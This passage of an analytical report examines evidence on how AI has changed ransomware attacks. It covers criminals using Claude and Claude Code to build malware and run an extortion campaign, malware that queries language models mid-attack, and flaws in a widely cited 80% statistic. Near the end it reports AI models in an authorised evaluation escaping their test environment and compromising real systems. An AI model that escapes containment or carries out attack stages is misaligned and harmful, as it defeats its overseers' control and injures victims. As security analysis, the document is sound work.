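Daniel talked about ransomware gangs at length in 2023 and 2024, but he explained their behaviour by money, not AI. Later evidence can therefore test only the Alliance's general conclusion that AI had brought "incremental improvements" and no entirely new threats. An attack can contradict the first part of that conclusion without contradicting the second. For example, if one person used an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps with little or no human direction between them) to do in a month what used to take a gang, the improvement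 would hardly be incremental, even if the victims faced a familiar crime.

### Writing the malware

People still supply the input, but they no longer have to be experts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a seller based in Britain who had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, the month the Alliance's report came out. The basic program cost $400, a full kit with a control panel cost $800, and a tool that disguises programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller developed the ransomware with Anthropic's model Claude and apparently could not write the encryption or fix faults without it.

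This is close to the evidence needed to support the claim about lower barriers to entry, because Anthropic could see from the seller's requests what the seller didn't know. Anthropic judged the ransomware capable but did not link it to particular attacks, so it is unclear how well it worked against real victims.

Malware that queries an AI model while it runs is a bigger technical change. Ordinary malware carries its code with it, and antivirus software can be updated to recognise that code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes newer programs that can get commands from a language model during an attack, or use it to disguise their own code.

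TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025) names five malware families that Google found: Fruitshell, Promptflux, Promptsteal, Promptlock and Quietvault. A Russia-linked group used Promptsteal against Ukraine, which looks more like espionage than crime for profit. Promptlock appears to be the program that Thomas Murray judged a proof of concept. Decipher's *Google* (2025) described the capabilities of Promptflux and Promptsteal as still nascent.

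Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described productivity gains, with attackers using AI to speed up reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. Malware that queries an AI model works in a new way, but viruses that rewrite themselves to avoid detection are decades old. This evidence suggests that the new malware is an early experiment and is consistent with the Alliance's conclusion.

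### The stages of a ransomware attack

A ransomware attack usually has five stages. The criminals get into a network, spread through it, steal data, encrypt the files and negotiate a payment. By late 2026 investigators had observed the use of AI in every stage, although the evidence for its use in live bargaining was little more than advertising.

The most detailed account describes an extortion campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal supplied a file of preferred methods, but Claude Code also made decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take.

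Claude Code looked for a way in by scanning thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses. In the survey for Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), however, malicious email was the root cause of 26% of ransomware attacks and phishing of another 24%, so AI-written lures may well matter more than AI scanning for gaining initial access.

Inside the networks, Claude Code identified important servers and collected passwords. An attack on British schools by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group also provides evidence about this stage. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 analysis for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu looked at the timing of the attacker's commands. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. Moving on to a new task took minutes. One would expect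 this pattern if a person chose the tasks and a language model handled the retries.

Baciu could not examine the attacker's own machine, so this use of AI is inferred from the attacker's behaviour. A person may have been copying commands to and from a chatbot. Apart from the encryption program, the attacker mostly used tools that come with Windows, and Baciu found nothing new among the other tools. This attack fits the Alliance's conclusion well.

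In the campaign Anthropic described, the AI then extracted and sorted data, picking out bank details, patient records and other material that the criminal could sell or use for blackmail. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of encrypting the victims' files.

The main case involving encryption is Jadepuffer, which the security company Sysdig documented in 2026. According to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), it can explore a network, steal passwords and data, and encrypt systems without a person controlling every step. It can also change its approach when something goes wrong. Two Sysdig researchers discussed it in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), which introduces it as one of the first documented cases of a language model conducting a ransomware operation from end to end. However,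 the researchers also found signs that a human attacker was directing the operation.

AI has certainly helped criminals prepare for negotiation. Claude Code analyzed victims' finances to work out how much to demand, from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, and wrote ransom notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* mentions that the now defunct Global ransomware group promoted AI chatbots for the negotiation itself, but the group's advertising is poor evidence that they worked.

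The 2025 campaign and Jadepuffer go beyond "incremental" change. Anthropic concluded that a single operator with AI could have as much impact as an entire criminal team. An agent that covers several specialities could make Daniel's "artisanal" cybercriminal viable again. The crime itself has changed much less, since victims still faced stolen data, a threat and a deadline. Anthropic did not report how many paid.

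### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. If AI drove most ransomware attacks, Daniel's remark about slow adoption would be plainly wrong. The paper is the source of the figure from MIT Sloan and Safe Security, which employs two of the paper's four authors.

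Siegel and colleagues got the figure of 80.83% by labelling eight ransomware groups as users of AI and counting every attack by those groups in 2024, rather than by checking each attack for signs of AI. They counted 2,272 attacks and divided by 2,811, which they called the total number of recorded ransomware events. This method would count all of a group's attacks even if the group had used AI only once.

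The total of 2,811 is also wrong, because it leaves out all but ten ransomware groups. Siegel and colleagues list those ten groups' attacks in a later table, and the 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. The remaining 19% of attacks came from two of the groups, Play and Medusa, but the table's heading describes all ten as "AI-associated", which would make the AI-associated share 100%.

The evidence for the labels is also thin. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, the paper cites general overviews from the US government's cybersecurity agency. For Akira, it cites a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is weak evidence of what Akira did in 2024. The paper does cite research on FunkSec's use of AI, but FunkSec accounted for only 74 of the attacks.

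The 2017 WannaCry outbreak, which Daniel often cites, needed no AI, but Siegel and colleagues gave it as an example of an AI-powered attack. They also attributed LockBit's habit of striking at weekends and on holidays to AI models, though criminals can time attacks that way without AI.

Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) soon turned a count of groups' attacks into a claim that criminals had used AI in 80.8% of the cases. In autumn 2025 the security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped the spread of WannaCry, publicly ridiculed the MIT Sloan paper for its lack of evidence. MIT Sloan then took the paper off its website and said it was updating it.

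Surveys of victims have since produced similar numbers. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) describes a survey in which 84% of victims reported that the criminals had used AI. In a survey by the security company Proofpoint, described in Greenberg's *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks*, 65% said AI had made the attack more effective. Victims rarely see how criminals prepared an attack, so these figures are better evidence of what victims believe than of how criminals used AI. Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, said that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had materially improved the attacks that lead to it, which is consistent with the Alliance's view in January 2025.

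### What attackers ask AI to do

Records of attackers' requests are much better evidence than labels or surveys. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Attackers had used Claude to develop attack tools, nearly always malware, in 574 of the accounts (69%), and to move through a victim's network in only 54 (6.5%). Most attackers were using AI to prepare for attacks, much as the Alliance had described.

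Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the second. Requests for help with phishing and building tools became less common, while requests for help inside a network the attacker had already entered became more common.

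Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise may come from better detection. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 are not a random sample even of the accounts Anthropic banned. The score measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded.

Biasini found three main uses of generative AI in the prompt logs that Cisco Talos collected: writing malicious software, scaling up criminal operations and searching for software flaws. The results depended heavily on what the attacker already knew. Skilled attackers got sophisticated tools, while novices could produce something that technically worked but did little, and they struggled to improve it.

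Guru and colleagues, by contrast, found that technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. The two findings are compatible, because a novice can get a lot of help from AI and still end up with a poor program. But Biasini's finding suggests that the British ransomware seller, who got capable malware with little skill, may not be typical. The Talos logs come from attackers who left them where researchers could collect them, so the most careful criminals are probably missing.

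Other assessments agree that people were still running most attacks. Microsoft found in March 2026 that people still directed the operations in which attackers used AI. A study by the security company Securin of thousands of victims of 117 groups found that AI was speeding up ransomware without fully automating it, according to MBT Magazine's *Ransomware Report Finds AI Accelerating, Not Replacing Human-Led Attacks*. The security company Malwarebytes said that attacks with a person at the keyboard "still dominated" in 2025, according to Channel Dive, but it also counted that year's first confirmed AI-orchestrated attacks.

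Geller (2026) reported in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says* that by October 2026 Microsoft was also discussing the automation of ransomware attacks. "Incremental" still fairly describes what the typical attacker in these records gains from AI, but not what the minority who hand over whole stages of an attack gain. That minority seems to be growing.

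### Daniel and the open letters of 2026

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, with more than 100 signatories. The letter warns of "a limited window" to strengthen defences and predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). Cisco is a member of the Alliance, but it is unclear whether the Alliance or Daniel signed.

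Daniel did sign a different letter that June, the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, in which security executives and researchers asked the US government to lift export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. UNB reported that Anthropic had taken the models offline to comply. The signatories argued that this deprived defenders of the best tools. The letter lists Daniel's title at the Alliance, but it gives affiliations for reference only, so his signature doesn't commit the organisation.

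The signatories wrote that AI was "greatly reducing the difficulty of finding flaws in software" and of writing code to exploit them. That goes further than anything Daniel said about AI in 2024. But it describes what the models can do, and Daniel was one of many signatories, so it can't be read as his revised estimate of what criminals are doing.

Biasini cites an incident disclosed in summer 2026, in which AI models in an authorised evaluation escaped their test environment, combined several software flaws and compromised working systems. Ransomware victims had not yet reported a corresponding shift towards attacks that exploit software flaws. In the Sophos survey, the share of attacks that began this way fell by 14 percentage points in a year, to 18%. However, a survey of past attacks would miss any very recent effect, and the share could also have fallen because attacks by email grew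 faster.
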